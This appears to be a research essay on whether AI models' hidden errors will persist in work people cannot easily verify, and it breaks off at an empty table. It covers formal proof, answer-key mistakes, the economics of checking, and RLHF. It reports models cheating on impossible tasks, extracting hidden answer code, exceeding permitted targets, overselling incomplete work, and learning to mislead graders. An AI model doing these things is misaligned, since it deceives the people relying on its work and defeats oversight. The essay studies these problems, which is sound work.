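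He also saw far more cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5. But around the time Opus 4.6 came out, he started assigning harder tasks where models are more likely to cheat, so he cannot tell how much of the increase was due to the model. Anyone who judges a new model by daily experience has this problem, which can make progress look smaller than it is.

A fixed test can make a newer model look better behaved even if it would behave no better on tasks at the limit of its own ability. Greenblatt argues that bad behaviour shows up most on tasks that are very hard for the model in question, and a test that was very hard for last year's model may be routine for this year's. Developers also work to improve their scores on existing tests. This led Greenblatt to doubt that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was as large an improvement as the company's measurements suggested, though he had not used the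 model and called his view speculation.

His evidence comes mostly from one person's unusual way of working, with models that newer ones have since surpassed. He also counts overselling as misalignment, where others might call it error. But whatever the cause, someone ends up relying on unfinished work that looks complete.

### Slopolis

Extrapolating from this experience, Greenblatt predicts a situation he calls *Slopolis*, in which even highly capable AIs produce poor work that looks good wherever checking is hard or human experts cannot settle their disagreements. The AIs may not know that the work is poor. He contrasts Slopolis with other simplified futures, including "Hackistan", where AIs cheat blatantly and people usually find out afterwards, and "Schemeria", where AIs clearly have long-term goals of their own. At the start of 2025 he thought Hackistan was more likely, but he now expects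 something closer to Slopolis around the time AI takes over AI research completely.

He does not think capability alone will prevent this, because developers may still be unable to grade hard-to-check work in training. But he is more hopeful than Wentworth that some employees at AI companies will notice the problem and be able to reduce it. The prediction also depends on how models are built. If they come to reason or store memories in a form people cannot read, which he considers likely before full automation, he would worry much more about scheming.

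Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour he had seen would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone. These forecasts are for tasks as hard for the models of April 2027 as his own projects were for Opus 4.6. He agrees that failures are concentrated near the limits of a model's ability, but he expects models to behave much better there. This is a serious problem for the view that sloppy errors will persist simply because better models are given harder tasks.

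But he thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist in work that is very difficult to check, where experts often disagree, programs cannot test the answer, and judging an answer may be almost as hard as producing one. In the invented model's terms, he expects developers to fix much of what goes wrong when *d* is close to *c*, but not when *d* is also far above *k*.

### What models do when they cannot succeed

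A model given a task it can't do may admit failure or submit an answer that only looks right. An error can go undetected only in the second case, so it matters which response is more common in better models.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) compared older and newer models from three families on questions of varying difficulty. The early models often avoided questions they could not answer. The larger models, which had more training to follow instructions, were much more likely to give a plausible wrong answer, and human checkers frequently overlooked the errors on difficult questions. There was no range of easy questions on which the models never erred or people could catch every error. Because all the models answered the same questions, the results show that visible failures can turn into hidden ones even when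 the work gets no harder. All these models are now long out of date.

Developers can test the same tendency today with impossible tasks. Ordinary benchmarks get easier as models improve, but no model can complete an impossible task, so the only acceptable result is an honest report of failure. According to Greenblatt's account of the safety report that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview, the model cheated on about 20% of such tasks even when the instructions clearly forbade it, a rate similar to that of earlier models. He found this somewhat alarming because he assumes Anthropic had been trying to lower the rate.

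A few months later, in June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run on the same agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. A customer who checked only whether the agent's answers passed the tests would have counted the cheating as success and arrived at the highest figure.

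The next generation did much better on a related test. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the target it had permission to work on in 48% of trials with a difficult or impossible task. Astra never did. This is the kind of progress at the frontier that Greenblatt anticipated in the 70% forecast. But the test measures only overstepping, and a model can stay within its permissions and still present bad work as good.

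If a model reports its failures honestly, people are less likely to miss them, even if it fails just as often. People could then work all day on tasks at the limit of the model's ability and accumulate few undetected errors. But a model can't report mistakes it hasn't noticed, and these are probably more common in work that is hard for anyone to check.

### When people hold back

People don't have to give better models harder tasks. Much of the work they assign to AI is routine, and better models should make fewer mistakes on it, as the error-elimination view predicts. Even at OpenAI, where researchers use agents heavily, they rarely used them for high-level planning between January and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. People there still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Johnston and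 colleagues found that Codex use was growing fastest among people other than software developers, for whom OpenAI first built the tool. New users may well begin with simple requests, which would lower the average difficulty of the work even as experienced users attempt harder tasks.

Buyers also have a financial reason to be careful. Suppose a job is worth $500 when done correctly, an agent's attempt costs $10, and checking the result costs $50. Even with a success rate of only 25%, each attempt gains $65 on average if the check catches every failure. If the check misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs $1,000, the average attempt loses $10. A sensible buyer will therefore give agents very difficult tasks only where failures are easy to spot. Models would then get the hardest tasks in the work where undetected errors are rarest, which is the opposite of what would have to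 happen for the moving-frontier view to be right.

But the buyer can do this sum correctly only if they know roughly how many failures the check misses. A buyer who wrongly believes it misses one in fifty will expect to gain $50 per attempt and go ahead. They won't see the mistake in their records until the missed failures cause damage that somebody traces back to the agent. Careful checking also gets harder when the volume of work grows faster than people can read it. According to Johnston and colleagues, the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025.

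A lab under competitive pressure may have no cautious option. Greenblatt expects that once AIs are capable enough, developers will quickly have to hand them nearly all safety research, including confusing, open-ended questions whose answers people cannot judge. The only good alternative he sees is to gain much more time. A business can turn down an AI payroll system and keep its accountants, though it loses some savings. If a lab keeps its AIs away from safety research, it must also slow down its work on more powerful models, or build them without the research that was supposed to make them safe.

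## What makes work checkable, and how far the limit can move

Giving models harder work does little harm while people can still tell good results from bad ones. If premise M2 is right, this will not last, because the limit of what can be checked (the verification frontier) does not stay ahead of the work people assign.

Locating that frontier requires setting a budget, a deadline and two success rates for checkers. A task might count as inside the frontier if the available checkers can reject at least 95% of bad submissions and accept at least 95% of good ones before anyone relies on the work. The second rate is needed because a reviewer could meet the first by rejecting everything. The frontier moves when the budget or deadline changes, even if nobody gets better at checking.

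Work can lie beyond the frontier for four reasons:

| Obstacle | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Checking costs too much | A careful review of a huge program would take experts years | More money, or cheaper ways to check |
| Experts disagree | Two philosophers read the same argument and reach opposite verdicts | Agreement on what makes an answer good |
| The outcome comes late | A drug may harm patients twenty years after they take it | An early measurement that predicts the outcome |
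| Nobody can follow the argument | A proof runs to millions of lines | A way to check each step without understanding the whole |

The faulty safety test in the opening example is work whose outcome becomes known late. The debate experiment showed that a task can also look uncheckable just because early attempts at it are so poor.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

AI researchers call a task *crisp* if it has a clear standard of success, and *fuzzy* if judging the result depends on taste or on opinions people dispute. Factoring a number is crisp, and choosing a research agenda is fuzzy. But crisp tasks are not always easy to check. A large program either has a security hole or it doesn't, but a team can search for months without finding out. And some fuzzy work is easy to check. For example, any reader can reject an essay that repeatedly contradicts itself.

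Many assignments have some parts that are easy to check and others that are hard to check, and a good score on the easy parts can hide problems in the rest. In August 2025 METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two open-source software projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and judged none of them ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and METR estimated that these needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time a person took to complete a whole task. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function that the maintainers' tests had missed.

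The sample was tiny and the model is long out of date, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. But automatic scoring can still be too generous. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as people did.

Checking is much easier than producing when an answer comes with its own evidence. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take enormous computing power, but anyone can multiply the factors to check them. Likewise, someone who reports a bug can supply an input that crashes the program. The opposite claim, that no input crashes it, is much harder to check, because a billion successful tests still leave some inputs untested. A proof can cover every input at once, and a checker can verify it step by step.

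### Machine-checked proof

Programmers and mathematicians write formal proofs in languages such as Lean and Rocq, which are precise enough for a small program, called the *kernel*, to check every step without understanding what the proof is about. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proof writing one of the best uses for language models. It does not matter if a model invents nonsense, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

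Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software projects. The best-known project to use it is seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic produced them with Theorem, a company that builds AI for verifying programs. They started from existing *fuzz tests*, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes on any of them. Claude extended these tests into proofs that the code cannot crash on any input under 64 megabytes, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details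 Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library.

The proofs are about 180 million lines long, according to OpenNET's Russian report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed.

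Comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years somewhat overstates the progress, because the seL4 team proved that the code does what its specification requires, which is much more than proving that it does not crash. But Claude also came closer to the seL4 result by proving that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression program, conforms to its public standard.

Progress has been even faster in mathematics. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean, which took 24 days. The result has about 43.1 million lines.

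The work exposed problems in the published articles. Most were minor, such as typographical errors or missing assumptions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps in the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves the theorem by another route. AI agents working with a proof checker found these mistakes, which human experts had made and peer reviewers had missed.

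People can also use a checker to verify work they do not fully understand. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked others to formalize one of his own theorems because he still had small doubts about the proof. According to a presentation published by Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified it with only minor corrections, without fully understanding it. In November 2026 Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for about 160 years. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checking programs accept it.

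M2 therefore looks wrong for mathematics and much of software. Machine-checked proof removes the fourth obstacle in the table and greatly reduces the first. It doesn't help with disagreement or late outcomes unless someone can state the disputed question mathematically.

### Whether the theorem is the right one

A kernel, the part of a proof assistant that checks proofs, confirms only that a proof establishes the theorem written in the file, so a file can pass the check while the paper's claim remains unproved. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, some with machine-checked files. According to Novaknown, about 38 of 290 such files proved a different theorem from the one the paper claimed.

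In pure mathematics, people can often catch this kind of error by reading a few lines. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude's machine-checked proof has 13 million lines. But a mathematician can find out what it proves by reading only the theorem's statement and the definitions that statement uses.

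Software usually requires more judgement. *libshrincs* (2026) is a program for digital signatures with proofs written mostly by language models. Its developers say human reviewers must still decide whether the definitions describe the intended scheme, the intended kind of security and realistic assumptions, and whether the theorem gives a useful guarantee. The no-crash proofs still allow many mistakes of this sort, because a program that ignored its input and stopped at once would never crash but would be useless.

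In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. Their company sells verification services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but several failures support it. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) describes a formally verified encryption library that gave wrong outputs because of a bug in a lower layer of code. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes testing a verified version of zlib and finding a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs.

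Careful developers list such dependencies in advance. When the Ethereum Foundation announced proofs about a system called SP1, it listed what readers still had to trust, including the theorem statements and the tools that translate the code into Lean.

People can sometimes write a specification once and reuse it many times. Theorem had AI translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq into Lean with about two person-days of human effort, and estimates that doing it by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years. Theorem's *lf-lean* explains that once people define a generator of specifications, the amount of verified work can grow without extra human effort. This is easiest when every task must meet the same kind of requirement, as translations do.

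Alignment research rarely offers anything so uniform. Proving that a model will never deceive its developers would first require a mathematical definition of deception that applies to the billions of numbers inside a neural network. A lab can prove narrower but useful claims, such as that its monitoring software never loses a record. But a proof about the faulty safety test might have assumed that misbehaviour always leaves a trace, in which case the kernel would have accepted the proof and the test would still have failed.

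### When the answer key is wrong

A model can also become too accurate to check reliably, even on questions with definite answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The specialists who contributed the problems also supplied the answers. GPT-6 Astra, with access to web search and programming tools, got 49 of the 50 right, for an average of under $3 each. When a model gets only one question wrong, a single mistake in the answer key can double its apparent number of errors.

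Mistakes in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 2 of 100 questions. A model that gets 20 of them wrong will disagree with the key about 22 times, and the model will usually be wrong. A better model that gets only one wrong will disagree about three times, and the key will be wrong in two of those cases.

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. In three collections based on published exercises and exams, they blamed the question, the answer key or the grader in 148 of 152 cases, and the model in four. One grading program gave the model no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. On a harder set of questions written by experts, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after corrections, partly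 because the physicists removed 86 of the 202 questions.

Those results support the error-elimination view, since many apparent failures turned out to be correct answers. They also show that a weak checker can contribute little to measuring a strong model. On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which the grader had marked every attempt wrong, so they would have missed any wrong answer that the grader marked correct because it matched a wrong key.

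When the grader rejected the model's answers, the physicists knew where to look and could rework the calculation. A disagreement about a safety proposal may also show where to look, but there may be no calculation that settles the disagreement.

Chandra and colleagues say that calculations with checkable answers come late in physics research. Before that, someone has to construct a theory, ask the right questions about it and turn those questions into calculations. Their own benchmark shows how hard that last step can be. An automated analysis found only after the final runs that two problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, and the team warns that other ambiguities may remain undetected.

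### The cost of finding rare errors

Even with a perfect checker, it takes many cases to show that errors are rare. Suppose a company wants to show that its model makes mistakes in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *n* is about 3,000. So the company would have to check about 3,000 cases and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If each case takes an hour to check, that is about a year and a half of full-time work for one expert.

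A single error in the sample raises the requirement to about 4,700 cases. A model that is good enough can also fail the test. If its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error.

A clean record is weaker evidence when the checker is imperfect. If reviewers miss three fifths of the errors, as in the invented example of hard tasks, 3,000 cases with no detected errors show only that the true error rate is below about 1 in 400. If nobody knows what share of errors the reviewers miss, the record puts no upper limit on that rate. The record also applies only to the kind of work the company sampled, so people can't rely on it for harder tasks.

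Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, goes further and argues that "better models are harder to audit". Wang's theorems mainly concern calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rather than the error rate itself. Let *ε* be the model's error rate, *m* the number of cases with known answers, and *L* a limit on how sharply the mismatch can change as confidence changes. In the worst case, even the best method of estimating the average mismatch will be off by about

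(*Lε*/*m*)^(1/3),

ignoring constants and a small logarithmic factor.

A lower *ε* reduces this uncertainty but doesn't make auditing easier, because the auditor then needs to detect much smaller mismatches. For the uncertainty to be as small as *ε*, *m* has to be about *L*/*ε*². With *L* equal to 1, that is about 10,000 cases for an error rate of 1 in 100, and about a million for 1 in 1,000. Merely detecting that a mismatch of this size exists takes far fewer cases, roughly 1/*ε*.

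The practical problem is smaller for accuracy than for calibration. On MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions, Wang estimates that calibration is 4.7 times as hard to measure. In 77% of 64 accuracy comparisons between older frontier models, the difference was large enough to distinguish from noise. Auditors can also save effort by choosing which cases to check instead of sampling at random. In one of Wang's examples, this makes the estimate about five times as accurate for the same number of cases.

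Another claim in *The Verification Tax* is too strong. Wang calculates that auditing a ten-step agent could take 1,024 times as much work as auditing a single step, but this assumes that sensitivity doubles at every step. Sensitivity might grow much more slowly in a real agent, though in the one real two-step system Wang measured, it was 2.16 times that of a single model.

Wang also argues that no AI judge, however capable, can measure a model's calibration without known answers. The proof uses two situations that look identical to the judge, although the model's confidence is accurate in only one of them. But a judge that can solve the problems can work out which answers are right and so tell the two situations apart. The impossibility result therefore applies only when the judge has no way to determine the answer. AI reviewers could still do a lot to check work on mathematics problems,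 but much less to check proposals that nobody knows how to assess.

### When machine labour outgrows human checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn the problem of costly checking into an economic model. It has two main quantities. The *cost to automate* a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The *cost to verify* the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time, experience and how long people must wait for feedback. As the two costs move apart, AI agents can carry out more and more work that people cannot afford to check. Catalini and colleagues call the difference the *measurability gap*, and sort work into four zones:

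| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The moving-frontier view is mainly about the Runaway Risk Zone, where Catalini and colleagues argue that companies will use unchecked AI work because it is profitable for them, even when it harms everyone else. In the earlier example, a job is worth $500, an attempt costs $10, and a missed failure costs the company $1,000. If the agent now succeeds 90% of the time and a check that catches every failure costs $150, the company earns an average of $340 per attempt without the check and $290 with it, so it skips the check. But if each undetected failure also costs other people $4,000, the average unchecked attempt leaves society $60 worse off.

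These figures are invented, and a different price could reverse the decision. A $50 check would be worth buying, and so would the $150 check if the company had to pay for the harm to others. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend legal liability for such harm and public investment in ways to verify AI work.

The model matches some of what has happened so far. Catalini and colleagues note that the first popular AI products made chat messages, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. Human attention has run short in security work, where Anthropic found that open-source maintainers had become a major bottleneck in dealing with flaws found by AI, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*. The median OpenAI researcher's fiftyfold increase in AI output also fits the model, since researchers' reading time cannot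 have grown nearly as much.

Machine-checked proof is the best evidence that verification need not be limited by human time. For the no-crash property, a computer checked 180 million lines of proof that no team of people could have read. People still had to specify the property, but they did not have to inspect each step or possible input. The gap can therefore narrow for some kinds of work while it widens for others. Catalini and colleagues predict a growing gap, but they accept that verification could keep up if people invest enough in it.

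Catalini and colleagues also worry that automation will reduce the supply of human checkers, a problem they call the *Missing Junior Loop*. Junior employees become experts partly by doing routine work, so if AI takes over that work, fewer people will learn to judge it. Testing this could take years of employment data, since today's senior reviewers learned their jobs before AI could do the routine parts.

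Treating verification as a matter of effort works well for a code review that takes 50 hours, but less well where experts disagree or the outcome has not happened yet. Even ten times as many reviewers would have missed the flaw in the faulty safety test.

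## Why training leaves the errors that graders miss

More reviewers would not have found the flaw in the faulty safety test, and more training might not have removed it. Developers train a model partly by scoring many of its outputs with a grader and adjusting the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If a flawed answer and a correct one get the same score, this process doesn't favour the correct one. Training should therefore remove the errors that graders catch and leave most of the ones they miss, which is premise M3 of the moving-frontier view.

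Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are correct, 80 have errors the grader can see, and 20 have errors it cannot see. Training then removes 90% of the visible errors and 10% of the hidden ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | 80 | 8 |
| Hidden errors | 20 | 18 |
| All errors | 100 | 26 |
| Hidden share of errors | 20% | 69% |

The model makes 74% fewer errors, so it is much better. But its developers can count only the errors their grader can find, which have fallen by 90%, and most of the remaining errors are ones the grader cannot find. Even without any intention to deceive, the model will probably keep making a mistake that the grader always overlooks, because the mistake never lowers its score.

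Filtering alone would not produce even the small drop in hidden errors. If the model merely learned to produce the kinds of output that pass, in their old proportions, 20 in every 920 would have hidden errors, or about 22 in 1,000, which is slightly more than before. On hard work, the increase can be much larger. If 100 outputs in 1,000 are correct, 700 have visible errors and 200 have hidden ones, then two thirds of the outputs that pass are wrong. Hidden errors fall only if the model learns something that prevents both kinds of error, such as a habit of rereading its sources.

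Training can also turn visible errors into hidden ones, because a model that cannot fix an error may still raise its score by making it harder to find. In the first example, 72 visible errors disappear. If the model had hidden just three of them instead of correcting them, the number of hidden errors would have risen from 20 to 21.

Bowkis and colleagues think this pressure could make errors harder to spot over time. Human researchers also write for reviewers' approval, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that training optimises AI-written research for it more strongly. They also warn that when agents design the metrics that other agents optimise, a hidden flaw in a metric would affect every method that agents later develop against it.

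Greenblatt's experience fits this account. In the Redwood Research essay, he writes that AI models seem to be improving faster at making their work look good than at making it good. When Opus 4.5 skipped parts of a task, they were typically parts that it was more likely to get wrong and that a program could not easily check. The models also tended to run narrow tests that they were very likely to pass, rather than test a finished program as a whole. Greenblatt guesses that training rewarded them for leaving out the parts where a failure would be obvious. He could not inspect the training, though, and he thinks poor engineering judgement probably explains some of the behaviour.

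### Would a breakthrough in physics prove a model reliable?

Wentworth expected slop in alignment research even from a model that can clearly do better, such as one that solves old problems in physics and makes surprising predictions that experiments confirm. His reason was that training can reward answers that play to evaluators' biases.

He thought this likely even before looking at any evidence, because work that is hard to check differs systematically from work that is easy to check, and skill at one may not carry over to the other. He also saw the pattern in the models of early 2025, which did their most impressive work in mathematics and programming contests and produced more slop as the work got harder to check.

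The pattern persisted in 2026, when GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of 50 research problems in theoretical physics, while METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed for them. But this does not show that biased grading is the cause. Models may also be bad at designing evaluations because they have few good examples to learn from, or because the work is harder for them. More capable models could overcome those problems, but a biased grader would keep rewarding the wrong answers.

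### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to observe this kind of selection directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers collect people's judgements of a model's outputs and train a second model, the *reward model*, to imitate those judgements. They then train the first model to get high scores from the reward model.

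In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained one version with a reward model built for this task and another with a reward model based on the general preferences of chatbot users. In the other task, a model wrote programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with only two or three simple tests on average, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

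Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers about passages, with three minutes per answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
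|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Before training, a wrong program typically failed an evaluator's first test, but afterwards wrong programs could pass all of an evaluator's tests. They were also harder to read and had fewer of the common slips that evaluators look for first. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved and misled evaluators far less often.

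The passage experiments had a serious flaw, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiments' code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models never saw the passage. The model in training saw only the beginning, which in 86% to 88% of cases contained too little information to determine the answer. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and learned to sound correct instead. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators also work with too little.

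Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the whole passage. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. This time training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the passage cut as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the text. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, though they found that about a third of the programming problems were also missing part of their text.

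The original figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The new result partly supports the selection argument, because accuracy rose once the grader had the information to recognise a correct answer. But the model in training got the same information, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the better grader. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strongly that incentive affects models in practice.

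*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) provides a clearer case. An AI evaluator supplied the reward by answering questions about each solution. The model's accuracy rose strongly at first but collapsed after much longer training, even as the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write formulaic solutions that the evaluator answered "Yes" to even when the solutions were wrong. Giving the evaluator the true answers to 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

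This helps in fields where developers can establish a few true answers at great expense, but it helps less with aligning superintelligence, where they have none. The researchers could also see the collapse only because they had the correct answers, since the reward alone would have shown steady progress.

### Scoring that discourages doubt

A grader can encourage undetected errors even if it catches every wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model loses nothing by guessing, so it should always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined scored answers this way. The tenth gave partial credit for admitting doubt, but perhaps less than for a fair answer containing a falsehood.

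Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, the first answers "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets eight right. Right-or-wrong scoring gives the first model 60 points and the second 68, although the second has also given 32 wrong answers. Developers who train or choose models by this score will favour the second. They can find its wrong answers with the answer key, but a user who asks similar questions has no key.

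Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, which the instructions should state openly. If a model should answer only when it is more than *t* confident, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, and the guesser in the example would score 36 against the honest model's 60. With *t* at 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

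This supports premise E3 of the error-elimination view, since developers could remove many confident errors just by changing how they score tests. But the change works only if the grader recognises wrong answers. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right, and the grader accepts 60% of wrong answers. The model's guess will then pass 64% of the time. If an accepted answer earns one point and a rejected one loses one, the model gains 0.28 points on average by guessing, though the penalty should have discouraged any guess with less than even odds of being right.

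### Do good habits carry over?

Developers might not need to grade alignment research if models can learn to be careful from other tasks. A model that checks its assumptions in thousands of programming and mathematics tasks may keep checking them when nobody can score the result. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as an example of the view that training on more and more kinds of checkable work will produce this general skill.

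Models write well, although nobody can state exactly what makes writing good. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can easily recognise good writing, so developers could train models to produce it directly with human feedback. Models' success at writing is therefore little evidence of how they will do on tasks where people's judgement is systematically wrong.

Experiments have tested smaller steps of this kind. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used results from thousands of models to sort the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty. They then trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and less as the gap widened, and it sometimes made a model worse. The levels also matched human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, poorly, so a developer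 may misjudge the gap between the questions a model is trained on and the ones it will face.

Kordi and colleagues trained their models to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning may carry over better. It did in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), where almost every training method improved results on harder versions of a task after training only on easy ones. But the benefit was close to zero or negative when the same procedure appeared in a different form. A two-stage training method did produce substantial transfer, so developers may be able to overcome this problem.

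*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) started with problems so hard that the model produced no correct reasoning to learn from. Rewriting them as multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions made them easier, and the model trained on its correct solutions to these versions. Its accuracy on the original problems improved more when the practice was closer to the real task, reaching 11.1% after training with four choices, 15.5% with ten choices and 18.9% with blanks to fill in. However, the method requires knowing the right answer in advance, because the multiple-choice version can't be written without it.

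Some training methods don't need people to supply correct answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for a logically consistent set of true-or-false labels, each easy for the model to predict from the others. Training on these labels matched or beat training on human labels, both on tasks with clear answers and on tasks that call for judgment. The method also worked for training a general-purpose assistant. This is the best evidence here for the error-elimination view, because it suggests that a model may already contain knowledge its graders lack and that developers can train it to use that knowledge.

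But the usual tests may be too kind to these methods. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried a range of them, including a cheaper relative of the consistency method, on data with three realistic complications:

- **Something more conspicuous than truth.** When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to sort public statements by factual correctness, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.
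- **Few or no bad examples.** The methods had to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on examples that were at least 99% safe. Given one of each, most would pick out the malicious one no more than 75% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.
- **Questions without an answer.** The methods were about as confident on political value judgements as on mathematics.

No method worked reliably on all three, and combining methods helped only somewhat. But one detector, trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, picked out the malicious commands 87% of the time when applied to the internal activity of a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model. One comparison between two old models is slim evidence that this kind of transfer improves with capability.

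The first complication resembles the faulty safety test, which detected the trace of planted behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. Canavan and colleagues discovered their failures because they had the true labels. They warn that in real use, such a method could fail unnoticed until the result was catastrophic.

Every experiment on transfer has this limitation, because researchers can measure whether a skill carried over only if they can judge the harder task. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing on work that experts can judge but laypeople can't, with laypeople as the graders, or on research that people finished after the model's training data ends. Either would be closer to alignment research than a mathematics benchmark is, but someone still has to know the answer.

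### What companies have a reason to fix

AI companies lose money when their models do bad work, and they want to automate their own research on more capable models. Greenblatt expects them to make real progress for both reasons. How much this reduces hidden errors in safety research depends on how they do it, and he describes four routes:

| How a company might fix the problem | What it would leave unfixed |
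|---|---|
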